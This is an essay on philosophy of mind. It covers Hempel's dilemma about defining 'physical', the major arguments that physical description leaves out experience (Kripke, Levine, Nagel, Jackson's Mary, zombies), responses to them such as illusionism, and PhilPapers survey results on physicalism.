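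Suppose, though, that this physicalism has a 5 per cent chance of being true, the best available dualist theory has a 1 per cent chance, and there is a 94 per cent chance that the truth is something nobody has thought of. Physicalism is then five times as likely to be true as its rival, but still 95 per cent likely to be false. Tomas could use it as a working hypothesis, but Rosa could not believe it. *Two construals of Hempel's dilemma* (Buzaglo, 2024) quotes David Pineda's remark that it is absurd to believe a thesis we know is most likely false.

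Smart gave a narrower defence, arguing that the only physics that matters for the mind is the physics of nerve cells. These consist of "ordinary matter", so we will learn nothing about the mind from revolutions elsewhere in physics. Neutrinos support his argument, since they pass through a brain with almost no effect, whatever their mass.

Firt, Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in a paper also called *Hempel's Dilemma*, reply that even the physics of ordinary matter is unsettled. In the standard version of quantum mechanics, which the mathematician John von Neumann set out in 1932, a system changes smoothly until someone measures it, then jumps to a definite state. Physicists disagree about what counts as a measurement, and a few have suggested that a conscious observer causes the jump. Firt and colleagues claim that the observer's mental states are an indispensable part of von Neumann's theory.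 Gyenis (2025), in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, disputes this. Von Neumann's book never mentions "mind", "mental" or "consciousness", and another version of the theory, Bohmian mechanics, makes the same predictions without giving observers a special role.

Gyenis is right that present-day physicists do not need minds in their theory. Smart needed the stronger claim that no later physics of ordinary matter will need them either. That claim is a reasonable bet, but even if true, it covers only brains and other ordinary things, while physicalism is supposed to cover everything.

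### A somewhat improved physics

According to Dahan (2019), Lewis proposed a compromise in which physicalists rely on an improved version of present-day physics that is not very different from it. This allows for the neutrino's mass, because giving a particle a tiny mass is the kind of improvement Lewis had in mind. It also excludes a physics in which tastes and smells are fundamental.

It is hard to say how much something can differ from what current physics describes and still count as physical. Stoljar complains that philosophers who define the physical by its similarity to current physics are coy about what the similarity consists in. In 1680, a follower of Descartes who expected a somewhat improved physics of collisions would not have counted gravity as physical, and a Newtonian in 1800 might not have counted the electromagnetic field, but both turned out to be physical.

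Past hopes that physics was nearly complete have also been disappointed, and Firt and colleagues give two examples. In 1903, two years before Einstein published the special theory of relativity, the physicist Albert Michelson wrote that all the more important fundamental laws and facts of physical science had been discovered, a claim he came to regret. Stephen Hawking suggested in 1980 that physicists might have a complete theory by the end of the century, but said in 2002 that he was glad the search would never end.

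In *Current Physics and "the Physical"*, Vicente tries to identify the principles of physics that are likely to last: energy, momentum, electric charge and a few other quantities are conserved, bodies have these quantities, and forces control how bodies exchange them. Physicalism then becomes the claim that nothing exists except these quantities, bodies and forces. Physicists have kept these principles through several changes of theory, and Vicente argues that the principles support causal closure, so the definition fits the reasons people have for being physicalists. But the mental force that some nineteenth-century scientists believed in would also control how bodies exchange energy, so it would seem to count as physical unless Vicente adds that no basic force is mental.

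### Impetus

Stoljar rejects the dilemma's third premise, that we must define physical properties by either current or finished physics. His counterexample comes from the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, who thought that someone who throws a stone gives it an *impetus*, which keeps it moving until air resistance and the stone's weight wear the impetus away. Buridan was wrong, so impetus is not in current physics and will not be in a finished, true physics. But it is clearly a physical property. If the world had been as Buridan described it, physicalism would have been true.

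Stoljar concludes that no single theory can define the physical, because there could always be another physical theory that describes different properties. We also can't define it by all the theories anyone ever formulates. If Neanderthals had outlasted our ancestors and never developed science, there would have been no theories of physics, but stones would still have had mass, and mass would still have been physical.

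Stoljar suggests instead that a property is physical if it belongs to a certain kind of theory, of which Buridan's, Descartes's, Newton's and quantum mechanics are all examples. These theories may have overlapping similarities but no single feature in common. Stoljar admits that he has not said what makes a theory one of this kind, but he points out that people understand many concepts they cannot define. That is true, and physicists did not need a definition to recognise the neutrino's mass as physical. A definition would be useful in harder cases, though, such as deciding whether a theory held by physicists in 3027 that includes basic tastes and smells is still purely physical.

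Some philosophers answer the dilemma by counting a theory as physical if it can be stated using only the terms of logic, mathematics, causes and laws. Tastes would then be physical only if that vocabulary could capture them. Stoljar objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that physicists also talk about mass, energy and electrons, and that it is ambitious to suppose that anyone could restate all of this in those terms.

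### Rocks, pains and vital forces

Another approach defines a physical property as the sort of property that rocks, planets and their parts have. Hempel's question does not arise, because this definition does not refer to any physical theory. But if panpsychists are right and even the particles in a rock are conscious, consciousness would be a physical property by this definition, which is not what physicalists mean by "physical". Barbara Montero raises a similar worry that rocks and trees are good examples of physical things only if Berkeley was wrong to think that everything is mental.

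Stoljar replies that every definition by examples has this weakness. If we explain "red" as the colour of blood and blood turns out to be green, our explanation fails, but nobody concludes that we do not understand the word "red". This is a fair defence of the concept. But nobody seriously disputes the colour of blood, whereas some philosophers believe that particles are conscious, and the physicalist wants to disagree with them.

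The quickest way to disagree is to define the physical as whatever is not mental. Philosophers call this the *via negativa*, or negative way, and Montero and Papineau have defended a version of it. The definition doesn't depend on what happens in physics, because people already have a fairly good idea of what pains, beliefs and desires are. But it could count some nonphysical things as physical. Driesch's entelechy, which was supposed to direct the growth of embryos, was not physical, but it need not have been mental either. And if Place and Smart were right that pain is a process in the brain, pain is both mental and physical, which the definition makes impossible.

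Vicente adds that physicalists reject astrological influences and telekinesis. They could define "physical" as "non-mental" when they argue about minds and as "non-astrological" when they argue about horoscopes, but the word would then change its meaning between arguments. They could instead make a single list of everything the physical is not, but it would never be complete.

Jessica Wilson keeps the useful part of this idea by defining physical things as those that current or future physics covers and that are not *fundamentally* mental. Pain counts as physical if it is a process in the brain, because brain processes consist of simpler events that are not themselves painful. Basic tastes and smells would not count, even if a finished physics included them. An entelechy is not mental, but it would count as physical only if physics also covered it.

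Stoljar objects that there could be a world whose basic properties are both mental and physical. Any physical duplicate of that world might be a duplicate in every respect, so, he argues, physicalism might be true there, and Wilson should not rule this out by definition. Ruling it out seems a minor drawback, since most physicalists would say that physicalism is false in a world whose basic particles have feelings.

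Philosophers are still looking for a definition of "physical". Davies (2025) argues in *Let's Get 'Physical'* that existing accounts capture only part of the concept. Others, including van Fraassen and Ney (2008), take the difficulty of defining it as a reason to treat physicalism as a stance rather than a thesis.

### Chomsky: no concept of body since Newton

The linguist Noam Chomsky thinks there is no definite concept of the physical to define. Descartes thought that bodies act only by contact, so he could ask whether anything people do, such as using language, is beyond what a body can do. Newton's law of gravitation implied that even planets act on each other without contact, and physicists never replaced Descartes's concept of body with another fixed one. On Chomsky's view, materialism and dualism both lost their meaning at that point, because there was no longer a definite concept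 of body against which to judge whether the mind is physical.

Chomsky thinks what remains is ordinary scientific inquiry. People can study language, vision and the brain, and try to connect what they learn. He often compares this to chemistry. Nineteenth-century chemists could not derive chemical bonds from the physics of their day, and the two sciences came together only after physicists replaced their own theory with quantum mechanics. He is willing to consider the idea that the mental is the neurophysiological at a higher level, but for now only "as a guide to inquiry", because nobody knows what future scientists will take the neurophysiological to be.

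The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his criticism as a choice. Philosophers who debate physicalism are either contributing to the scientific study of the mind or doing something else. If they are contributing to the science, they mislead people by calling their work metaphysics. If they are doing something else, their method is unclear, and it is strange that people who say they trust scientific methods would want another one.

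Stoljar accepts the first option. He says that philosophers of mind are interested more in the limits of the scientific project than in its details. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams argued that any science produces an objective description of the world, one that doesn't depend on a particular point of view. We don't need to know what F, G and H are to ask whether such a description could ever account for experience. Stoljar also argues that if physicalism had no clear content, Hobbes and Smart, who accepted it, and Descartes, who denied it, would all have been very confused, which he finds incredible.

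This is a good answer to the charge that the debate is pointless, but it replaces a question about what the world contains with one about what scientists can explain. Du Bois-Reymond thought no scientist would ever explain sensation, but still believed that an exact copy of Caesar's body would have Caesar's thoughts.

Chomsky's own example suggests a more direct reply. Physicists had to change their theory before they could account for chemical bonds, but they did not add bonds to it as a basic ingredient. Bonds turned out to depend on electrons and nuclei, which have no chemistry of their own. A physicalist can say that the mind will likewise turn out to depend on things that have no mental properties of their own, however much physics changes first.

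### Do dualists face the same dilemma?

A dualist who says that pain is not physical also has to explain what "physical" means. Firt and colleagues further argue that Hempel's dilemma affects any revisable theory that explains what we observe by a deeper structure. They borrow a distinction from Einstein to illustrate this. Thermodynamics starts from general observed facts, such as that nobody has ever found perpetual motion. Statistical mechanics explains those facts by the motions of molecules, so it is a theory of deep structure.

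A dualist who wants to explain experience must offer a deep structure too, such as a theory of the soul or a set of laws linking experiences to brain states. Firt and colleagues point out that current dualist theories predict only what ordinary generalisations and physicalist theories already predict. They conclude that these theories are probably either false or very partial, and that nobody knows what will replace them. A dualist can avoid the dilemma by offering no theory and treating the mind as a black box, but Firt and colleagues consider that position too poor to be worth examining. In their view, Hempel's dilemma reflects a general scepticism about theories that may change and gives no reason to prefer dualism to physicalism.

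Buzaglo disagrees. When scientists abandon a theory, they often stop believing in unobservable things such as caloric fluid, but they still believe in rocks and boiling water. He thinks pains are more like rocks than like quarks, because they are among the things that theories are supposed to explain. A dualist can therefore say that pains do not depend on anything physical, without proposing a deep structure that later scientists might reject. He also argues that only physicalists need to worry about physicists adding sensations to their basic theory, because only physicalists say that nothing mental is basic.

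The last point is correct, but it helps physicalists more than Buzaglo allows. If a physics with basic sensations would refute physicalism, then physicalism already excludes something definite and does not become trivially true whenever physics expands. Wilson can also use the word "pain" in her ban if it is clear enough for dualists to use in stating their view.

### Physics as a way of telling situations apart

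Gyenis compares theories by the differences they allow people to detect between situations, rather than trying to say what physical things are. A situation is a region of space and time, such as a particular room for ten minutes. Its *empirical content* according to a theory is the set of the theory's descriptions that fit what observers can measure there, as accurately as the theory requires. The theory's *empirical structure* is the partition of all situations into groups with the same empirical content.

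Take four of the sessions in which Rosa and Tomas press a hot probe to a volunteer's arm. In A and B the volunteer is in severe pain, and in C and D the anaesthetic has removed it. Suppose that psychologists can find no other difference, and that physicists can find differences between all the sessions except C and D. The groups are:

- psychology: {A, B} and {C, D}
- physics: {A}, {B} and {C, D}

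Each of the physicists' groups fits inside one of the psychologists' groups, so the physics *refines* the psychology. Whenever psychologists can tell two sessions apart, physicists can too. In symbols, where e_T(R) is the empirical content of situation R according to theory T, a theory T supervenes on a theory T′ if, for every pair of situations R₁ and R₂:

e_T(R₁) ≠ e_T(R₂) implies e_T′(R₁) ≠ e_T′(R₂)

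This condition would fail if the physicists had grouped the volunteers as {A}, {B, C} and {D}. Psychologists could then tell B from C, because only one of them was in pain, but physicists could not.

Gyenis defines *empirical structure physicalism* as the claim that today's other sciences, including psychology, supervene in this way on both current and future physics. He argues that the part about current physics is plausible even though current physics is incomplete. If one volunteer says "yes" and another says "no", the two words move the air differently, and a physicist can measure the difference. As far as he knows, different results on any psychological test would also differ physically.

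The part about future physics depends on the history of science. Newton's predictions for the orbit of Mercury are out by 43 arcseconds a century, so over a million years none of his descriptions fits the planets' movements. Einstein's general relativity corrects this error and does without Newton's gravitational force. But astronomers can still use Einstein's theory to tell apart any two situations they could tell apart with Newton's. Gyenis thinks this pattern is usual. Physicists often stop believing in things their earlier theories described, but they would be very unlikely to discard a theory if that meant losing the ability to detect some difference. So future physics will probably refine current physics. If current physics refines psychology, then future physics will refine psychology too, whatever F, G and H turn out to be.

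This is a precise claim that someone can believe now, and the discovery of neutrino mass did not threaten it. Its weakness is that it excludes little. Eccles, who believed that the mind acts on the junctions between nerve cells, could probably accept it, because a spoken word moves the air whether a soul or a brain started the movement. Epiphenomenalists can accept it too.

Gyenis admits that his thesis is not metaphysical and does not define "physical". To deal with dualism, he adds a principle that we should have little confidence in a mental difference between two situations if we cannot detect it using any successful theory. But many dualists do not claim that such differences exist. Chalmers, for example, thinks that laws of nature tie experience to the brain, so two people in the same physical state would have the same experiences. He thinks only that these laws could have been different.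 Gyenis compares situations in the actual world, so his principle does not count against this view.

### What Rosa believes

Rosa needs a stronger claim than Gyenis's, and one less tied to a single theory than Melnyk's. She could say that everything depends wholly on basic properties that are not mental and are broadly like those physicists now attribute to rocks and planets, though the list will change. "Broadly" is vague, but people can believe vague claims, just as they can believe that a man is tall without knowing the exact height at which tallness begins.

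Rosa can also describe what would make her claim false. Jeffrey Poland, who defends a physicalism based on future physics, expects physicists to find a place for the mind much as they once did for electromagnetism. But physicists could not derive electric charge from mechanics, so they added it to their list of basic properties. If they have to add pain to that list, Rosa is wrong. If they can explain pain through more basic physical properties, as they did the chemical bond, she is right, even if later physics discards every particle in today's Standard Model. The discovery that neutrinos have mass should not have changed her confidence of 0.9, but a physics with basic tastes and smells should reduce it almost to zero.

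She has less to say about the rest of "everything". Suppose physicists discovered a basic property that was not mental but was unlike anything now in physics, perhaps one found only in living cells. Rosa might call it physical because physicists had discovered it, or she might decide that the vitalists had been right. Her belief doesn't determine which answer is correct, and she may never have had an opinion about it.

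## Arguments that physical description leaves out experience

Rosa would be wrong about physicalism if physicists had to add pain to their list of basic properties. Since the 1970s, several philosophers have argued that we can already tell, without waiting for physicists, that even a complete physical description of a person leaves out what her pain feels like. Du Bois-Reymond said something similar in 1872 but still held that the mind depends on the body, whereas some of the later philosophers concluded that physicalism is false.

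### Pain and C-fibres

Place and Smart thought that experiences just happen to be brain processes, as one man's table happens to be an old packing case. In *Naming and Necessity*, lectures first published in 1972, Saul Kripke argued that identities of this kind cannot just happen to hold. Some terms, which he called rigid designators, refer to the same thing in every possible situation where that thing exists. "Benjamin Franklin" is rigid, but "the inventor of bifocals" is not, because someone else could have invented them. Kripke thought "heat" and "the motion of molecules" are both rigid. If both terms refer to the same thing, heat could not have been anything other than the motion of molecules. The identity is necessary, even though scientists needed experiments to discover it.

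Kripke then turned to pain. His example was the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, which stands for whatever process a physicalist thinks pain is:

- If pain is the firing of C-fibres, neither could possibly occur without the other.
- It seems possible for C-fibres to fire without pain, and for someone to be in pain when no C-fibres are firing.
- We cannot explain this away as a misleading appearance.
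- So pain is not the firing of C-fibres.

People can also imagine heat without moving molecules, but Kripke argued that what they imagine is something else that feels hot to them. This is possible, but it isn't heat, because heat is what normally causes the feeling, not the feeling itself. Pain is different, because any state that feels like pain is pain. Someone who imagines the feeling without the C-fibres has therefore imagined pain without them. Kripke said that God could create heat just by making molecules move, but to create pain would have to make C-fibres fire and also make the firing hurt.

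Physicalists usually reply that they can explain why pain and brain states seem separable. Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) suggests one explanation. We imagine a brain state by putting ourselves in a state like the one we would be in if we saw it, but we imagine a pain by putting ourselves in a state like the pain itself. Because these are separate exercises, we can always imagine the pain occurring without the brain state, even if the two are necessarily the same. Our ability to imagine them apart is therefore weak evidence that they are different things, though this doesn't show that pain is a brain state.

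Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, turned Kripke's argument about what pain is into one about what we can explain. Heat melts ice and makes metal expand, and once physicists have shown how moving molecules do these things, nothing important about heat remains unexplained. Similarly, physiologists can show how C-fibres make a person wince. But our concept of pain also includes how it feels, and nothing about C-fibres explains why their firing should feel like that, and not like a tickle or like nothing at all. The argument runs roughly as follows:

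- A physical explanation of pain would show why, given the physical facts, pain has to feel as it does.
- Nothing we know about C-fibres shows this.
- So "pain is the firing of C-fibres" leaves the feeling unexplained, even if it is true.

Levine called this the explanatory gap. People stop asking why molecular motion is heat once they understand the physics, but they go on asking why C-fibre firing hurts. This counts against a reply Smart might have given, that an identity needs no explanation because nobody asks why Bill Sikes is Bill Sikes. The gap does not show that anything non-physical exists. In *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, Levine distinguished the claim that physicalist theories leave experience out of the world from the claim that they fail to explain it. He argued that being able to imagine the mental and the physical existing separately does not establish the first claim. According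 to Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, he has since come to doubt that physicalists can close the gap and has moved towards strong emergentism, the view that complex systems have new features that do not follow from those of their parts.

### The bat and the lightning

Place had compared experiences to lightning, which turned out to be an electrical discharge. Nagel thought comparisons like this hide the problem. He defined a conscious organism as one for which there is something it is like to be that organism. This is presumably true of bats, most of which navigate by the echoes of their own shrieks. When a person imagines having webbed arms, catching insects in her mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day, she is imagining what it would be like for *her* to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat.

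Nothing similar prevents her from learning how a bat's brain works. Nagel explained the difference roughly like this:

- Only creatures that can take up a bat's point of view, at least partly, can understand what its experiences are like.
- Scientists make a description more objective by relying less on any particular point of view.
- So a more objective description of the bat takes us further from what its experiences are like.

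A Martian scientist without eyes could understand what lightning is. He would not know how a flash looks to people, but the look is only an effect that lightning has on them, so physicists can ignore it when they describe lightning. They likewise describe sound as waves in the air and ignore how it sounds. But if we want to understand the look or the sound itself, a description that leaves it out is about something else.

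Nagel accepted that people can often know what one another's experiences are like, because they are similar enough to share a point of view. His argument therefore does not depend on experiences being private. The similarity comes in degrees. Some blind people, for example, detect objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and may be able to imagine roughly what a bat's sonar is like.

Nagel said it would be a mistake to conclude that physicalism is false. He thought we do not yet understand how it could be true, just as an early Greek philosopher would not have understood the claim that matter is energy. But he thought we have some reason to believe that sensations are physical processes, even without understanding how they could be. Suppose someone who has never heard of metamorphosis locks a caterpillar in a safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later. She has good reason to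 think that the butterfly was once the caterpillar, even if she has no idea how it changed. Nagel also hoped that people would develop an "objective phenomenology", a set of concepts that could convey to a person blind from birth something of what seeing is like, though he expected it to leave something out.

A physicalist can reply that a description of a state need not put the reader in that state. A complete account of drunkenness does not make anyone drunk, and this is no defect in the account. In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson (1982), who thought he had a better argument against physicalism, also pointed out that physicalism makes no special claims about human powers of imagination. If people cannot imagine what sonar is like, the reason may be only a limit of human imagination.

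### Mary and the tomato

Jackson called himself a "qualia freak" because he found it obvious that no physical information captures the smell of a rose. Others did not, so he looked for an argument that would persuade them. He first described Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups with perfect consistency because he sees two colours where everyone else sees one red. Jackson argued that we could learn everything about Fred's eyes and brain and still want to know what the extra colour is like.

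His other example became much more famous. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television. She learns every physical fact about colour vision, including which wavelengths from the sky reach the eye and how the brain then makes a person say "The sky is blue". When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. The encyclopedia entry *Knowledge Argument* notes that C. D. Broad had made a similar argument in 1925. Broad imagined an archangel who knew the structure of ammonia but could not have predicted its smell.

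Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, set out the argument in this form:

- Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
- At that point there is still something about them that she does not know, because she finds it out when she leaves the room.
- So there are truths about other people that the physical account leaves out.

The argument is about other people because, while Mary was in the room, there were no facts about her own experience of red for her to know. A physicalist can accept that she has a new experience when she leaves. But other people's experiences had a feature all along that she knew nothing about. Jackson argued that physicalists cannot dismiss this, because they say that the world is *entirely* physical, which implies that someone who knows all the physical facts knows all the facts.

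The philosopher Paul Churchland objected that the argument would refute dualism too. Mary could watch black-and-white lectures by a dualist about the laws of the soul, and she would still learn something when she saw the tomato. Jackson replied that black-and-white lectures could teach her all of physics but not everything about experience. This answers Churchland, but the argument then depends on the assumption that people can learn every physical fact from lectures. A physicalist who thinks that what it is like to see red is a physical fact can deny that Mary knew all the physical facts.

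David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argued that Mary gains the ability to imagine, remember and recognise the experience of red, without learning any truth about other people. Similarly, someone who has read every book about cycling still has to learn how to ride, but need not be missing any facts about bicycles.

Jackson agreed that Mary gains these abilities but doubted that they are all she gains. He imagined that she had once heard a lecture on whether we can know anything about other minds. After seeing the tomato, she thinks she now knows what other people experience, then remembers the lecture and worries that she is generalising from one case. Her abilities stay the same throughout, so she must be worrying about a fact. This reply is good but not decisive, because people can doubt a truth that follows from things they already know, as a student may doubt a theorem she has just proved.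 Jackson admitted that he could not prove that Mary learns a fact and claimed only that it was highly plausible.

Other physicalists accept that Mary learns something true but say that it concerns a fact she already knew, so her learning it doesn't show that the physical account leaves anything out. A tourist who has memorised a map of Lisbon still learns something when she realises "I am on this street". The street was already on her map, but she can now think of it in a new way. On this view, Mary similarly gains a new concept of a brain state she had already studied. She could not have gained it in her room because people can get this concept only by having the experience.

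The comparison is not exact. Jackson agreed that Fred's knowledge that he himself is seeing the new colour is no problem for physicalism, because nobody else could have that knowledge whatever the world was like. But he thought Fred also knows what the colour is like, which is a fact about his experience rather than about who or where he is. Physicalists who appeal to new concepts therefore have to explain how a concept can seem to reveal a new quality without revealing anything new.

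### From conceivable zombies to possible ones

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), David Chalmers used the example of a zombie, an exact physical copy of a person that says "ouch", complains about its headaches and writes books about consciousness, but has no experiences. Lange had imagined a world of such creatures in the 1870s. Jackson described an argument of the same kind, which he called the modal argument and traced to Keith Campbell and Robert Kirk.

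Let P be a complete statement of the physical truths about our world, and Q the statement that someone is conscious. Then the argument is:

1. "P and not Q" is conceivable.
2. If "P and not Q" is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If "P and not Q" is possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

Hardly anyone disputes that if zombies are possible, physicalism is false. According to physicalism, a world that duplicated all our physical facts would also duplicate our experiences, but a zombie world would have the same physical facts without the experiences. This holds even if physicalism is only a claim about how our world happens to be because, as Jackson pointed out, if a physical copy of us could lack something that we have, then we have something more than our physical features.

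Some philosophers deny that zombies are conceivable. Daniel Dennett argued that people who claim to imagine them have not thought hard enough about everything a zombie would have to do. He compared them to someone who claims to imagine an unhealthy body whose organs all work perfectly. Jackson thought the zombie argument rested on a disputable intuition, and noted that Kirk had come to doubt it.

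More physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. They point out that someone can conceive of water that is not H2O, although Kripke showed that such water is impossible. The link between brain and experience may likewise be necessary even if no one can work it out by reasoning alone.

Chalmers replied that people who conceive of water without H2O are imagining a possible world but misdescribing it. In that world, some other clear liquid fills the lakes and comes out of taps, and they wrongly call it water. A zombie world could be misdescribed in the same way only if it contained or lacked something that merely resembles experience, but whatever feels like an experience is one. Chalmers claims that no amount of further reasoning would reveal a contradiction in the idea of a zombie, not that everything a person thinks she can conceive is possible. A child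 may think she can conceive of a largest prime number, but further reasoning would show her that there isn't one.

A physicalist can still say that the necessity is real and that the special concepts Mary acquires explain why nobody can see it. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers asks whether we could conceive of physical copies of ourselves that lacked these concepts. If we could, the concepts are as hard to explain physically as experience was. If we couldn't, zombies would have the concepts too. But zombies don't know what red is like, because they have no experiences, so the concepts cannot explain what Mary learns. A physicalist can reply that Chalmers is assuming that Mary's knowledge amounts to more than a zombie's physical state. The argument therefore gives people who already have good evidence that pain is a brain process little reason to change their minds.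 But it does show that they have to accept a necessary truth that no amount of physical knowledge and careful reasoning would reveal.

### An inner nature that physics does not describe

Bertrand Russell suggested a different answer in 1927, which philosophers now call Russellian monism. Physicists tell us that a thing with mass resists acceleration and attracts other things, but not what mass is in itself, if it is anything more. The same is true of charge and every other property in physics. Perhaps these properties have an inner nature, and experience belongs to it or comes from it.

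On this view, Mary knew only the structure of the physical world when she was in her room, meaning how its parts are related and what they do. When we think we are conceiving of a complete physical copy of a person without experience, we are conceiving of something with the same structure but a different inner nature. Chalmers accepts that his argument does not rule out this view. The view is also compatible with causal closure, because experience would be part of the things that physicists call causes.

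The problem Russellian monism faces depends on what the inner natures are. If they are simple experiences, the view is a kind of panpsychism and has to explain how the experiences of particles add up to one person's headache. Du Bois-Reymond raised the same objection to conscious atoms. Rosa's belief would also be false, because she thinks that nothing basic is mental. If the inner natures are not mental, Rosa could be right, but nobody knows how they produce experience. Russellian monism gives a reason why physics might never close the explanatory gap, but it doesn't close the gap itself.

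### Jackson changes his mind

In *Postscript on Qualia* (1998), Jackson wrote that he no longer accepted his own argument. He still thought that Mary seems to learn something new about the world, but he now considered this an illusion.

Jackson's reason was that purely physical causes take Mary from not knowing what red is like to knowing. Light from the tomato affects her eyes, which affect her brain and leave a memory. He proposed as a rough rule that our opinions should not go beyond what is needed to explain why we hold them. Since physical causes fully explain Mary's new opinion, she is not justified in thinking that it reveals anything non-physical.

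He then tried to explain why people are so sure that she learns a new fact. Finding out how things are related usually takes work. For example, someone has to collect many records to know whether the weather in Chicago is typical for the time of year. Jackson thought that seeing red gives us information about complicated relations of this kind all at once and without effort. It therefore feels like information about a simple inner quality, much as we see at a glance that something is round. No physical quality fits, so people conclude that the quality must be non-physical.

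In *Mind and Illusion*, Jackson argued that when someone seems to see a square, her experience represents something as square, as a sentence can, but there need not be anything square in front of her or in her mind. He argued that redness is likewise a property that Mary's experience represents the tomato as having, and that she mistakes it for a property of the experience itself.

Jackson thought that physicalists should expect it to be possible, in principle, to derive what red is like from physics. He therefore disagreed with those who say that experience follows necessarily from the physical facts but that nobody could derive it from them. He compared deriving experience from physics to deriving the temperature of a gas from the motion of its molecules. We can derive temperature because "temperature" means whatever makes a gas behave in certain ways, and physicists have found that molecular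 motion does this. If we could not, he argued, we might as well conclude that gases have moving molecules but no temperature.

Most philosophers who must choose between science and their intuitions choose science, and Jackson said that he had "capitulated" to the majority. His change of mind is not evidence against the argument, and his new reason depends heavily on causal closure. A dualist who thinks that the mind acts on the brain will deny that physical causes fully explain what Mary comes to believe. An epiphenomenalist, who accepts closure, will say that Mary is directly aware of the quality of her experience, so she doesn't infer it from its effects. Jackson's rule is reasonable for opinions about distant things, but it less clearly applies to a pain someone is feeling now.

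### Illusionism

Illusionists go further than Jackson and say that experience, as philosophers usually describe it, does not exist. Keith Frankish gave the view its name in 2016, and Dennett had long defended something close to it. Illusionists accept that people see tomatoes and feel pain, but they deny that these states have inner, felt qualities beyond what the states do. They say the brain keeps track of its own activity in a simplified way, which leads people to judge that the states have such qualities.

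If this is right, Mary has no special quality to discover, and zombies lack nothing that we have. Illusionists still need to explain why nearly everyone is convinced that felt qualities exist, but that is a question about what people believe and say, which neuroscientists know how to investigate.

Critics of illusionism object that an illusion is itself an experience. If it seems to someone that her tooth hurts, then it does hurt. Illusionists reply that "seems" here means only that her brain represents her as having a certain quality, and a representation can be false. This reply is consistent, and it avoids every argument in this debate. But accepting it means giving up something people are more certain of than any theory in physics, and many philosophers think nothing could justify that.

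### Does "plus" mean plus?

Thoughts raise a related question because they are about things, a feature philosophers call intentionality. A belief about Paris, for example, is about a city that may be hundreds of miles away. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke argued that it is hard to find any fact that gives a word its meaning. Suppose someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. Perhaps by "plus" she had always meant "quus", where *x* quus *y* is the same as *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and is otherwise 5. Her earlier answers all fit both rules.

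Adding that she is *disposed* to answer 125 doesn't help. People are also disposed to make mistakes, and nobody has any disposition about numbers too long to read in a lifetime. We can predict from her dispositions what she will say, but not work out what she ought to say. This is a problem for dualists as well as physicalists, because a feeling that accompanies the word "plus" doesn't fix an answer for every pair of numbers either. Many physicalists look for a solution in the causes or biological functions of mental states. A heart can fail to do what hearts are for, and perhaps a brain state can represent something wrongly in the same way.

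### What the arguments do to a policy

Kripke's argument about pain and Chalmers's argument about zombies are about what exists. If either succeeds, Rosa's belief is false, but Tomas doesn't have to change anything in the laboratory. C-fibres will still fire when people are in pain, and drugs that stop them will still bring relief. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, separate the method from the belief by rejecting physicalism and holding that experience is fundamental, while still accepting physics as an accurate account of how nature behaves.

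Levine's explanatory gap has the opposite effect. Rosa can accept the gap and keep her belief, but a permanent gap would defeat the purpose of Tomas's policy.

Nagel's argument is also mainly about method. Scientists can explain lightning and sound because they leave behind the human point of view. He thought that whatever physics comes to include, it will have to be objective. If objectivity is the reason physics leaves out experience, a new physical theory will leave it out too.

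Philip Goff makes a historical version of this argument in *Galileo's Error* (2019). In 1623 Galileo wrote that the book of nature is in the language of mathematics. Size, shape and motion are easy to put into numbers, but the taste of a lemon is not, so Galileo said that tastes, smells and colours exist only in the person who perceives them. Goff argues as follows:

- Galileo made a mathematical physics possible by setting sensory qualities aside.
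- The success of a method with the things it kept is no evidence that it will succeed with the things it set aside.
- So the past success of physical science gives us no reason to expect a physical explanation of experience.

This is a fair warning to anyone whose only argument is that physics has explained everything else. But Galileo's decision does not bind later scientists, who have added fields and electric charge to his list and returned to studying the senses. Physiologists can explain, for example, why a mixture of red and green light looks yellow by how it affects three kinds of cell in the eye. Goff could reply that this explains which colours look alike but not why they look like anything. His argument also does not affect the evidence for causal closure, which comes from the search for special forces in the body and not from attempts to explain experience.

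Mary's case would cause trouble for both Rosa and Tomas. Mary has followed Tomas's policy to the end and has every possible physical explanation of colour vision. If she still has something to learn about what other people experience, the policy fails there, and Tomas could not blame a lack of time or money or say that a better theory might come along. Even though a policy is neither true nor false, he would have good reason to expect this one to fail to explain experience.

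If Lewis is right that Mary gains only an ability, Tomas can reply that she has missed no truth and his policy has not failed. If Lewis is wrong, Tomas can say that he never expected the policy to work everywhere, like the doctor who orders a blood test for every fever. Mary reaches the limit only after finishing neuroscience, and real neuroscientists are so far from finishing that they can learn little from it about what to try next. Tomas can also ask what method he should use instead. Mary finds out what red is like by looking at a tomato, and his policy allows him to do the same. His experiments already rely on volunteers who feel pain and report it. But looking at a tomato does not explain why a certain brain state goes with a certain experience, so it is not a rival method of explanation.

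If Tomas wants that explanation, he could follow Chalmers and look for basic laws that connect brain states with experiences. He would still be using scientific methods, because he would be testing his ideas against evidence. But he would have abandoned his policy of looking for a *physical* explanation of experience. He can therefore defend the policy as the best available for now, but if Mary does learn a new fact, he cannot defend it as one that could eventually explain everything.

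### How many philosophers accept physicalism

The latest large survey of philosophers' opinions dates from autumn 2020. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed the survey. The table gives the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. The percentages can add up to more than 100 because people could choose more than one answer.

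| Question | Answers | People who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Mind | Physicalism 52%, non-physicalism 32%, other 17% | 1,733 |
| Zombies | Inconceivable 16%, conceivable but not possible 37%, possible 24%, other 24% | 1,610 |
| Is there a hard problem of consciousness? | Yes 62%, no 30%, other 8% | 998 |
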